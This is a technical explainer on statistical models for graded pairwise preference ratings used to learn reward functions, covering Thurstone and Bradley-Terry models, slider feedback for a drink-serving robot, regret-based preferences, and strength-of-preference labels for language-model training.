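# Modelling Graded Preference Ratings on a Continuous Scale

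## Graded comparisons and the rewards behind them

In a graded paired comparison, a person judges which of two options is better and by how much. Statisticians have analysed such judgements since the 1950s, at first for tastings and product tests. Researchers in robotics and machine learning now use them to estimate a reward function, which gives every possible output a number, with higher numbers for outputs people like better. A program can then search for outputs that score well.

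*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that serves drinks in a kitchen. The customer may care about both the drink (milk, orange juice or water) and the route, since a path over the stove can warm the drink or catch a pan handle. Suppose that the customer watches two videos. In the first, the robot brings orange juice over the stove; in the second, it brings water the long way round. She compares them using a slider placed between the videos. Each end means that the video on that side is far better, and the middle means no preference. She likes juice more than she minds the stove, so she sets the slider a little less than halfway from the middle to the first video's end.

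The annotator answers such a query by setting a slider, whose recorded position is the rating, μ. It runs from -1 (second video far better) to 1 (first video far better). The analyst assumes that the annotator attaches an unobserved number to each video, its latent reward r. The reward gap, Δ, is the first video's latent reward minus the second's. Learning a reward function from ratings means inferring values of Δ from many values of μ, and then inferring r from those values of Δ.

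### Rewards as weighted features

Work on robots usually assumes a linear reward, r = w · φ, which is short for w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ. The φs are features of a trajectory (the path the robot takes) that a computer can measure, such as distance to the goal or collisions with objects. A domain expert normally picks them. The ws are unknown weights that express how much the annotator cares about each feature.

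Suppose the drink query has three features: whether the drink is juice (1 or 0), the seconds the robot spends over the stove, and the metres it travels. Let the customer's weights be w = (1.5, -0.4, -0.5). The first trajectory has features (1, 3, 2), so its latent reward is 1.5 - 1.2 - 1.0 = -0.7. The second has features (0, 0, 3) and a latent reward of -1.5, so the reward gap Δ is 0.8. The gap can also be computed directly from the difference in features, as Δ = w · (1, 3, -1), which is why linear rewards are easy to fit.

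Text has no comparable list of measurable features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often take a trained language model and replace its final output layer with a "head" that returns a single number. The head is a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response (4,096 in LLaMA 7B). The reward still has the form w · φ, but training adjusts φ along with w. The linear reward over known features is a special case of this neural reward model in which the arithmetic is easy to see.

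### From noisy utilities to choices

The classical models deal with simpler answers than a slider position. In a strict choice, the annotator only names the better option. A soft choice also allows "about equal". People are inconsistent in both cases. For example, an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone's 1927 psychology paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made this inconsistency the basis of measurement. Thurstone assumed that the perceived excellence of each sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever sample seems better at that moment.

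In this report's notation, the annotator perceives U₁ = r₁ + e₁ and U₂ = r₂ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are random errors, and chooses the first option when U₁ is larger. This happens exactly when e₂ - e₁ is less than Δ, so the probability of choosing the first option is F(Δ), where F(x) is the probability that e₂ - e₁ is less than x. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the whole family of models this way, and the models differ only in F.

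In Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the errors are independent and normally distributed with a common standard deviation s. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2·s, so the first option wins with probability Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cattelan fits this model to the answers of 303 students in Vienna who were asked which of two foreign universities they would prefer for a semester. With the error difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the estimated worth is 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The predicted share for London is therefore Φ(0.421), or 66 per cent. In the raw counts, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, which also gives London 66 per cent if the undecided are split evenly.

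The Bradley-Terry model, now the standard one for language models, follows from errors of another shape. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(-e⁻ˣ). Write a for exp(r₁) and b for exp(r₂). Then:

1. The density of U₁ at a value u is a·e⁻ᵘ·exp(-a·e⁻ᵘ).
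2. The probability that U₂ falls below that same u is exp(-b·e⁻ᵘ).
3. The product of the two is a·e⁻ᵘ·exp(-(a + b)·e⁻ᵘ), and integrating it over all u gives the probability that the first option wins.
4. With the substitution t = e⁻ᵘ the integral becomes that of a·exp(-(a + b)t) from zero to infinity, which is a/(a + b).

Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + exp(-Δ)), which is logistic(Δ). For the drink query, logistic(0.8) is 0.69, so under this model the customer would pick the juice about seven times in ten. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the extreme-value argument to papers of 1965 and 1967. Zermelo had already derived the formula for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and his co-authors collect many other derivations, some of which do not assume noisy perception, so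 the formula's success is weak evidence that people's errors are Gumbel.

In practice the choice between the two models seldom matters much. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and when the normal model has the same spread, the two curves nearly coincide. At a reward gap of 1, the first option wins with probability 0.73 under Bradley-Terry and 0.71 under Thurstone, and at a gap of 3 both give 0.95. The relative difference is larger in the tails. At a gap of 5, the worse option wins about one time in 150 under Bradley-Terry and one in 340 under Thurstone. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) cites the near-identical estimates as one reason for preferring Bradley-Terry, along with the logistic function's simple closed formula, which Φ lacks.

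### What a choice leaves out

If the customer picks the juice and makes no error, the robot learns that w₁ + 3w₂ - w₃ is at least zero. Every set of weights that satisfies this inequality remains possible, including one in which she has a very strong preference for orange juice.

Information theory can measure how much the robot learns from a strict choice. If the robot assigns probability p to the first video winning, the answer carries on average -p·log₂(p) - (1 - p)·log₂(1 - p) bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = ½. The robot generally learns less than that, because some of the uncertainty in the answer is only the annotator's noise. Suppose that the robot assigns equal probability to Δ = 2 and Δ = -2, so that the answer has one bit of uncertainty. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better video only 88 per cent of the time at that gap, so noise accounts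 for 0.53 of the bit and the robot gains the other 0.47. It gains almost nothing when the annotator finds the two videos nearly equal, which is the case the "about equal" button is meant to address.

Wilde and colleagues state the one-bit limit for choice feedback in general, but a soft choice has three possible answers and can therefore convey up to log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A slider with 21 positions can convey at most 4.39 bits, and far less if the annotator's random error spans half the slider.

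Even with a slider, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels. Adding 10 to both latent rewards in the drink query gives 9.3 and 8.5, but the difference is still 0.8 and every choice probability stays the same. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers to every comparison although one of them likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Statisticians fix the level by convention, for instance by setting one option's reward to zero or making all the rewards sum to zero. With language models, both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the fit. A response with a reward of 3 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

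Doubling every reward in the example does change the predicted share for juice, from 69 to 83 per cent. Choices therefore carry evidence about the size of Δ, but only through how often annotators contradict themselves or each other. This is why Thurstone took the spread of the errors as the unit of his scale. How often people prefer an option is an indirect guide to how strongly they prefer it, and in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he constructed a case in which observers notice two unequal differences equally often.

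### Graded scales before the slider

The obvious remedy is to ask judges how strong their preference is. Henry Scheffé published an analysis of such answers in 1952, the year of Bradley and Terry's paper. *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique* (Jameel, 2025) applies his method to potato chips. Each judge tastes two products and answers 3, 2 or 1 for a strong, moderate or slight preference for the first, 0 for no preference, and -3, -2 or -1 for the same degrees of preference for the second. Half the judges taste the pair in one order and half in the other.

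In Jameel's data, fifteen judges who tasted chip A before chip B gave a mean score of -0.2, a slight preference for B. Fifteen others who tasted B first gave a mean of 1.2, a much stronger preference for B. Half the difference between the two means is B's lead over A, 0.7 points. Half their sum, 0.5 points, is the advantage of being tasted first. Jameel found no significant effect of order over all six brands, so the order advantage for this one pair may be due to chance. Scheffé's method thus treats the scores as numbers, so a step from 0 to 1 counts as much as a step from 2 to 3.

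Seven levels became a common format. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reanalyses a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on such a scale. Between ribbons 3 and 4, twelve strongly preferred ribbon 3, thirteen moderately and one mildly; three had no preference, and one moderately preferred ribbon 4. A strict choice would have shown that most preferred ribbon 3, but not how strongly. Two of Agresti's models use only the order of the seven levels, without assuming that they are equally spaced.

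The slider in the drink query takes the same approach, but has many more positions, most with no words attached. Wilde and colleagues present it as an extension of soft choice for robots, where each query takes a person's time and the robot can ask only a few. The basic method in language-model training is still the yes-or-no label. Liu and colleagues describe annotators comparing two responses to a prompt, and developers fitting a reward model to the winners with the Bradley-Terry formula. Some developers also ask how much better the winner is, and then have to decide how to use the answer.

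### A curve and an error

Any model of ratings needs two assumptions. The first is a response curve, which maps the reward gap to the noiseless rating ψ, the position the annotator would mark if she made no error. The second is a noise assumption, which describes how the recorded rating μ scatters around ψ. Wilde and colleagues, for instance, use a straight line that goes flat at the ends of the slider, with normally distributed error.

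Both assumptions affect the learned reward. If the customer marks 0.4 and her response curve is a straight line that reaches the end of the slider at a reward gap of 2, the mark implies a gap of 0.8. If the line reaches the end only at a gap of 5, the same mark implies a gap of 2. If she answers the query three times, marking 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the best estimate of ψ under normal errors is the mean, 0.5, which implies a gap of 1.0 on the first line. Under errors that allow for an occasional outlier, such as double-exponential errors, the best estimate is the median, 0.4, which implies a gap of 0.8 on the same line. One cannot tell from the slider positions alone which pair of assumptions is right.

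Graded data require both assumptions. This is easy to overlook, perhaps because the two merge into the single function F in a strict choice.

### Summed reward or regret

When each option is a stretch of behaviour, researchers usually assume that the annotator compares the total reward the robot earns across all the steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and argue that it is often the wrong quantity.

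In their simplest example, a robot loses one point of reward per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose clip A starts five steps from the goal and ends three steps away, while clip B starts three steps away and ends five away. Each clip lasts two steps and has a total reward of -2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Most people would prefer clip A, in which the robot moves toward the goal.

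Knox and colleagues propose that annotators respond to regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is V(start) - (summed reward + V(end)), where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position. For clip A this is -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0, and for clip B it is -3 - (-2 - 5) = 4. Putting the difference into the logistic function in place of Δ gives clip A a 98 per cent chance of being preferred. Another of their examples compares a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward, because the penalty has yet to arrive, but the second has the lower regret.

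Summed reward has a further weakness because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the free constant. Adding 2 points per step, from -1 to +1, changes none of these comparisons, but it changes the best policy from reaching the goal as quickly as possible to staying away from it for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues prove that when trajectories can differ in length, even unlimited preferences generated from summed reward may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, while preferences generated from regret do identify one.

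With human annotators in a grid-world task, they also found that regret predicted the answers better and led to better-aligned policies. This evidence comes from one fairly simple domain. The regret model also requires more of annotators and analysts, since annotators must be able to recognise good play and the analyst must recompute V for each candidate reward, which the experiments do only approximately. The two models agree when both trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. The drink videos meet those conditions if the robot starts from the same spot each time and the customer ends up with a glass in her hand, but short clips cut from the middle of a task usually do not.

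## Deciding what a rating stands for

When the customer marks 0.4 for the video with the juice, she may mean that it is moderately better, that most people would prefer it, or that she leans towards it without being certain. The analyst has to decide which of these the number stands for before choosing a response curve.

On the strength reading, the rating measures the size of the reward gap. On the probability reading, it gives the probability p = (1 + μ)/2 that a randomly chosen person prefers the first option, so a rating of 0.4 means that 70 per cent would. On the confidence reading, the rating's distance from the middle of the scale shows how sure the annotator is that she has picked the better option.

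The three often rise together, since people tend to notice large differences, agree on them and feel sure about them. But exceptions are easy to find. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two corrections to a chatbot's answers. One removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer both times, although the medical correction matters far more. The table adds two more cases.

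| Comparison | Size of the gap | Share preferring the first | Annotator's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer without a spelling error, and the same answer with it | Tiny | Nearly all | High |
| Accurate and dangerous medical advice | Very large | Nearly all | High |
| Juice and milk, for a customer who loves juice | Large | Perhaps half | High |
| Two drug doses, one of them fatal, judged by a layperson | Very large | Perhaps half | Low |

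The drug doses pose a problem even when an annotator tries to report strength. Suppose she thinks the first dose has a 60 per cent chance of being the safe one, and the safe dose is better by 10 units of reward. Her expected gap is 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. A change of format that is certainly worth 2 units has the same expected gap, so it would get the same mark.

Annotators may also differ in how they interpret a rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people interpret identical questions differently and construct preferences on the spot. They argue that developers should find out whether annotations measure a preference before asking how to combine them.

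### Log-odds and distances

Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = logistic(Δ), so reading the rating as a probability gives a gap of Δ = ln(p/(1 - p)), the log-odds of a vote for the first option. A rating of 0.5 then means p = 0.75 and a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. A rating of 0.9 means p = 0.95 and a gap of ln 19, or 2.94, which is 2.7 times as large. If the rating is instead proportional to the gap, the second gap is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times the first. The last column below uses a straight line that reaches the end of the slider at a gap of 2.

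| Rating | p | Gap as log-odds | Gap on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 5.29 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | 2 or more |

Near the middle, the log-odds are close to 2μ, so the two columns almost match. They diverge towards the ends, and this can change what the robot does. Suppose the customer marks 0.5 for juice over water when the routes are identical, and 0.9 for avoiding three seconds over the stove when the drinks are identical. On the straight line, juice is worth 1.0 and each second over the stove subtracts 0.6. If the robot can fetch juice only by spending 1.4 seconds over the stove, it should do so, for a net gain of 0.16. In log-odds, juice is worth 1.10 and each second subtracts 0.98, so the same trip gives a net loss of 0.27 and the robot should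 bring water.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) applies the log-odds formula to actual vote counts. In the paper's robot simulations, 50 simulated evaluators compare two clips, and the algorithm converts the share of votes into a difference in total reward. The formula is correct there because the researchers generated the votes from a logistic model, but it is still very sensitive at the ends. Going from 25 votes to 26 changes the estimated gap by 0.08, going from 48 to 49 changes it by 0.71, and a unanimous vote makes it infinite. A slider read as a probability has the same problem, because an annotator who drags it all the way to the end reports an infinite preference.

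### The wisdom of the crowd

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the probability reading a precise form. They assign each answer level a number Z between 0 and 1, which in slider terms is (1 + μ)/2. They treat each annotator as a random draw from the whole population that uses the language. Their one assumption is that, for every prompt x and every pair of responses y₁ and y₂,

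E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ is preferred to y₂ | x).

The average rating of a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 80 per cent prefer it, the ratings must average 0.8, however many levels the scale has. The researchers call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article by Galton about a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

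With yes-or-no labels, the assumption is almost true by definition, since the average vote of randomly drawn people is the vote share. With more levels, it becomes a claim about how people answer, and it can be false. In the spelling error example, everyone prefers the corrected answer, so the population share is 1. But if every annotator calls it "slightly better" and the analyst scores that as 0.75, the ratings average 0.75. The ox analogy is also loose. Everyone at the contest was estimating the same weight, but an annotator who marks how much better a response is isn't estimating a vote share.

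Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest closing this gap by changing the instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75 per cent of the population think the first response is better. An annotator who followed this rule would give the spelling correction the top mark, as the assumption requires. But she would then be forecasting other people's opinions, and her rating would no longer show how much the correction matters.

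Granted the assumption, the paper proves two results about finer scales. The usual training loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. All scales that satisfy the assumption therefore lead to the same best-fitting reward model if data are unlimited. When data are limited, finer scales can help because individual labels scatter less around the population share. Suppose that the share is 0.8 and that annotators divide their answers between the two nearest levels:

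| Levels | How annotators answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% mark 1, 20% mark 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% mark 1, 40% mark 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% mark 1, 80% mark 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The paper proves that graded labels never give a larger Rademacher complexity than yes-or-no labels. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise, and a smaller value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The result does not imply that five levels are always better than three, because annotators who use only the two end positions can satisfy the assumption on any scale, and their labels vary as much as yes-or-no labels do.

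The paper's experiments simulated annotators with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which scored response pairs from a public dataset. The researchers turned the score differences into probabilities and drew labels at each level of detail so that the labels averaged out to those probabilities. They then trained two small reward models five times on each label type. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the smaller model picked the better response 76.7 per cent of the time after training on yes-or-no labels, 80.2 per cent with three levels, 81.0 per cent with five and 81.9 per cent with the exact probabilities. For the larger model, the figures were 82.4, 85.8, 85.8 and 87.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed between label types by about half a percentage point or less.

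A second experiment held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset rose by about one percentage point. Training on ties alone failed, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

The simulated labels were constructed to satisfy the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, so the experiments show how much finer labels can help when it holds, but not whether human ratings satisfy it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects more broadly that methods which treat strength levels as soft labels have no mathematical model of how people assign those levels. The wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption only partly answers this objection, because it specifies the average rating but not how each person chooses a rating.

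### Asking for strength in money

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need ratings on the strength reading, which economists call cardinal feedback, where the size of the number matters as well as its order. They argue this because training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts. When they followed 100 validation examples through a training run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the examples rose. To judge whether such a trade-off is worthwhile, a developer has to know how much each gain and loss matters. In their example, model A fixes a medical error worth 100 units, while model B is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

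They turn this into an impossibility theorem with a short proof:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 is better on one of them and model 2 on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about both comparisons but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2.
3. Both developers give the same answers to every comparison, so their datasets are identical.
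4. Any training algorithm must return the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

To measure preference strength directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for their hypothetical willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They chose money because, if value is linear in money, five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a 5 on a five-point scale need not mean five times as much as a 1. Amounts of money also have no fixed maximum, so answers don't pile up there as they can at the end of a slider. In some cases, annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

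Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, produced over 25,000 judgements. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The results look sensible in the examples shown. One annotator preferred a proper explanation of data structures to a response containing only a spreadsheet error code by 6.34, while a pair of acceptable definitions of "nuclear family" got 0.13. However, agreement between annotators was modest, at about 67 per cent on a small set of shared pairs.

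The researchers then tested whether the Bradley-Terry model could predict these amounts from choices alone. They trained one language model on the choices and another on the amounts, and compared each model's implied reward gaps with the amounts for held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92 per cent smaller for the model trained on amounts. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that the choices lack. It is weaker evidence that the amounts are the true reward gaps, because both models were scored against the amounts and only one had trained on them.

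Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This argument seems mistaken, because the model assumes logistic error within each comparison but assumes nothing about how reward gaps vary across comparisons.

In their most direct test, annotators chose between whole models. Each pair of models differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could judge the entire difference. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, against 83.3 per cent for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. Training on choices was therefore enough in most cases, but did badly when strength changed the answer.

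In ordinary chatbot training the gains were more uneven. The model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6 per cent of held-out pairs, and the model trained on choices in 51.1 per cent. When the researchers weighted each pair by willingness to pay, the figures became 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on choices did better, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent. One would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards large gaps and away from small ones.

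### What repeated choices can recover

The best reply to the impossibility theorem is that choices reveal strength of preference when people make mistakes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains why, though it is not a response to Whitfill and Slocum. If one set of utilities generates many Bradley-Terry comparisons of each pair, the standard estimate recovers those utilities up to an added constant. The two developers in the theorem never contradict themselves, so how often they choose an option does not reveal how strongly they prefer it. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) also studies this error-free case, with unlimited comparisons.

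Whitfill and Slocum respond that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe how often each response would win. But a reward model pools information across pairs, so this argument isn't decisive. In the drink example, an analyst could estimate the customer's three weights from a thousand different pairs of videos, each judged once, if the linear reward and the Bradley-Terry model were correct.

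The spelling example is harder to answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a Bradley-Terry model in which noise varies by prompt. The first response wins with probability logistic(Δ/q), where Δ is the gap between the responses and q is the noise on that prompt. Multiplying both Δ and q by 10 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices reveal only the ratio of Δ to q. Suppose the spelling correction has a gap of 0.46 and a noise of 0.1, because the error is easy to see, and the medical correction has a gap of 46 and a noise of 10. Both win 99 per cent of the time. The standard model fixes q at 1 everywhere, so it assigns each a gap of 4.6, and more votes would only make the analyst more confident in these wrong estimates. Thurstone's case of unequal differences that observers notice equally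 often had the same structure.

Differences between people add another difficulty, because a majority can prefer the response that is worse on average. If 70 people gain 1 unit from the first response relative to the second and 30 lose 10 units, the first wins the vote although the average gap is -2.3. *Distortion of AI Alignment* therefore limits its recovery argument to a single set of utilities, and notes that it is not obvious whether comparisons help as much when they come from a mixture of users. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more favourable in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, calling training on human choices a "decent utilitarian aligner" in their analysis of a version that clips the learned rewards. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue by assuming that only the developer's preferences need to be satisfied.

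### Strength and agreement in HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength labels carry information by checking whether an annotator's strong preferences predict another annotator's choices better than weak preferences do. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compare the same two responses and rate the strength of their preference as 1, 2 or 3.

For each pair with at least three ratings, "Modelling Graded Preference Ratings on a Continuous Scale" sets one annotator's rating aside and keeps the case only if all the others preferred the same response. It averages the others' ratings, uses the size of that average as the strength of the evidence, and checks whether the annotator whose rating was set aside chose the same response. The development data gave 7,165 such checks.

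| Average strength of the others | Checks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.98 to 4.32 points. In the larger training portion, with 57,566 checks, the difference was a similar 4.20 points.

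The design makes agreement look higher than it is. When three annotators split two to one, only the check on the dissenter counts, because in the other two checks the remaining annotators disagree with each other. When all three agree, all three checks count. The totals exactly match what 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split pairs would produce if every pair had three ratings. In that case, 4.8 per cent of pairs had a dissenter, but only 1.6 per cent of checks failed. Perfect agreement in 3,929 checks is also unusual for human judgements. It could arise if the publisher had dropped pairs with strongly conflicting ratings before release, and the audit does not rule this out.

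Taken at face value, the results count against reading HelpSteer3's levels as vote shares. If a strength of 1 out of 3 meant μ = 1/3, the share of people who prefer the chosen response, p, would be 2/3. Once two annotators agreed, a third annotator would agree with them with probability (p³ + (1 - p)³)/(p² + (1 - p)²), which is 60 per cent at this strength and 70 per cent at a strength of 1.5. The observed rate was 96 per cent, so even people who gave the lowest rating usually had a preference that others shared.

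The rise in agreement fits the confidence reading, since people should agree more often when they are surer. But Khorasani and colleagues caution that the audit does not show that confidence is calibrated. If it were, people who are 90 per cent sure, for example, would be right nine times in ten. The audit also does not show that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

The strength reading fits equally well, and the audit cannot distinguish a large reward gap from a small gap with little noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 98 per cent of the time whether the gap is 4 with a noise of 1 or the gap is 1 with a noise of 0.25. Adding more annotators would not help, because their agreement depends only on the ratio of gap to noise. Distinguishing the two requires asking people to trade one improvement against another, as Whitfill and Slocum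 did when they had annotators choose between whole models.

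## Fitting the basic slider model

The slider model of Wilde and colleagues uses the strength reading. The annotator judges the reward gap as a fraction of the gap she would consider "far better" and marks that fraction on the slider, with random error. To fit the model, the robot has to infer both her weights and the gap at which she moves the slider all the way.

### From reward gap to noiseless rating

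The model starts from the maximum reward gap, δ, which is the largest difference in latent reward between any two trajectories the robot could perform. For the customer with weights of 1.5 for juice, -0.4 per second over the stove and -0.5 per metre travelled, suppose the favourite trajectory brings juice over 2 metres and avoids the stove. Its reward is 1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5. Her least favourite brings water over 3 metres and spends 5 seconds over the stove, for a reward of -2.0 - 1.5 = -3.5. Then δ = 0.5 - (-3.5) = 4.

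She may push the slider to the end well before the gap reaches 4. The saturation parameter, α, is the fraction of δ at which she does so, and it lies above 0 and at or below 1. The saturation point is the product β = αδ. If α is 0.5, β is 2, and the noiseless rating is

- ψ = Δ/β when Δ lies between -β and β,
- ψ = 1 when Δ is β or more,
- ψ = -1 when Δ is -β or less.

Suppose the first video shows juice and the second water, and the juice trajectory spends one more second over the stove and is one metre longer. The reward gap is Δ = 1.5 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.6, so the noiseless rating is 0.6/2 = 0.3. This assumes that the rating is a linear function of the reward gap, which is the simplest choice of curve.

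δ is unknown to begin with because it depends on the customer's weights. For any candidate weights, though, the robot can easily compute δ by scoring every trajectory in its collection and subtracting the lowest score from the highest. Wilde and colleagues used collections of 200 trajectories in their main simulations and 120 in their user studies.

Since α and δ only ever appear as a product, one could estimate β directly, but α has the advantage of not depending on the units of reward. Multiplying all the weights by 10 also multiplies Δ, δ and β by 10, but leaves α and every predicted rating unchanged. Slider ratings therefore cannot determine the overall size of the weights, and the analyst has to fix it by convention, for instance by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. The unit of reward here is the length of the slider, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model it is set by the noise.

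Tying β to δ assumes that the customer would use the end of the slider for at least the most extreme pair in the collection, which may be false if all the trajectories are decent. It also makes β depend on trajectories she may never see. Suppose the engineers add one in which the robot drops the glass, with a reward of -9.5. Then δ rises from 4 to 10. If α stays at 0.5, β rises to 5 and the predicted rating for the same two videos falls from 0.3 to 0.12. Re-estimating α can correct for this, since α = 0.2 restores β = 2, but an estimate of α from one collection may not be valid for another.

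### What an exact rating leaves possible

We assume for now that the customer makes no errors and the slider is continuous. If g is the difference between the two videos' features, then Δ = w · g. In the example, g is (1, 1, 1). The table shows which weights remain possible after each kind of answer.

| Answer | Condition on the weights | In the example, if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict choice of the first video | w · g ≥ 0 | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0 |
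| Rating of 0.3 | w · g = 0.3β | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0.6 |
| Rating of 1 | w · g ≥ β | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 2 |

Each set of three weights is a point in space. A strict choice keeps the points on one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space. A rating between the ends of the slider keeps only the points on a single plane parallel to that one. A rating at the end keeps a smaller half-space, whose boundary is farther from the origin and so excludes weights that give only a small positive gap. With more than three weights, the planes become hyperplanes.

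The robot does not know β, so a rating of 0.3 gives it only the equation w₁ + w₂ + w₃ - 0.3β = 0. This equation is still linear, and the same geometry applies with β as a fourth unknown. A second rating lets the robot eliminate β. Suppose the customer also marks 0.4 for the earlier drink query, where g was (1, 3, -1). Whatever β is, the second gap must be 4/3 times the first, which simplifies to w₁ = 5w₂ - 7w₃. The customer's true weights satisfy this, since 5 × (-0.4) - 7 × (-0.5) = 1.5.

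Each additional exact rating between the ends of the slider adds another such equation, unless its query repeats information from earlier ones. Three ratings are enough to determine three weights up to their overall size, whereas strict choices can only narrow the range of possible weights.

### The worst-case bound

Wilde and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. The feasible set is the set of weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. To score a candidate w against the true weights w\*, they use a performance measure such as alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The worst-case error is the largest value of 1 minus this measure over the feasible set. The theorem states that for the same queries, the worst-case error from exact slider ratings is never larger than that from exact strict choices. The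 proof is short:

1. Take any query, and suppose that the customer's true weights favour the first video. A strict choice leaves the weights with w · g ≥ 0.
2. If she marks ψ = 1, the slider leaves the weights with w · g ≥ β. Since β is positive, all of them also satisfy w · g ≥ 0.
3. If she marks a ψ from 0 up to but not including 1, the slider leaves the weights with w · g = ψβ. The right-hand side is at least zero, so these weights satisfy w · g ≥ 0 too.
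4. If she favours the second video, the same argument works with the signs reversed. So for every query, the slider's feasible set lies inside the one from strict choice.
5. The same is then true after any number of queries, because the robot keeps only the weights that survive all of them.
6. The largest error within a set cannot exceed the largest error within a bigger set that contains it.

The proof uses only the sign of β, so the robot doesn't need the value of β. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) states the same bound for rewards that are any function of a set of parameters. The flat planes are specific to linear rewards, but the argument about one set lying inside another also applies to nonlinear rewards.

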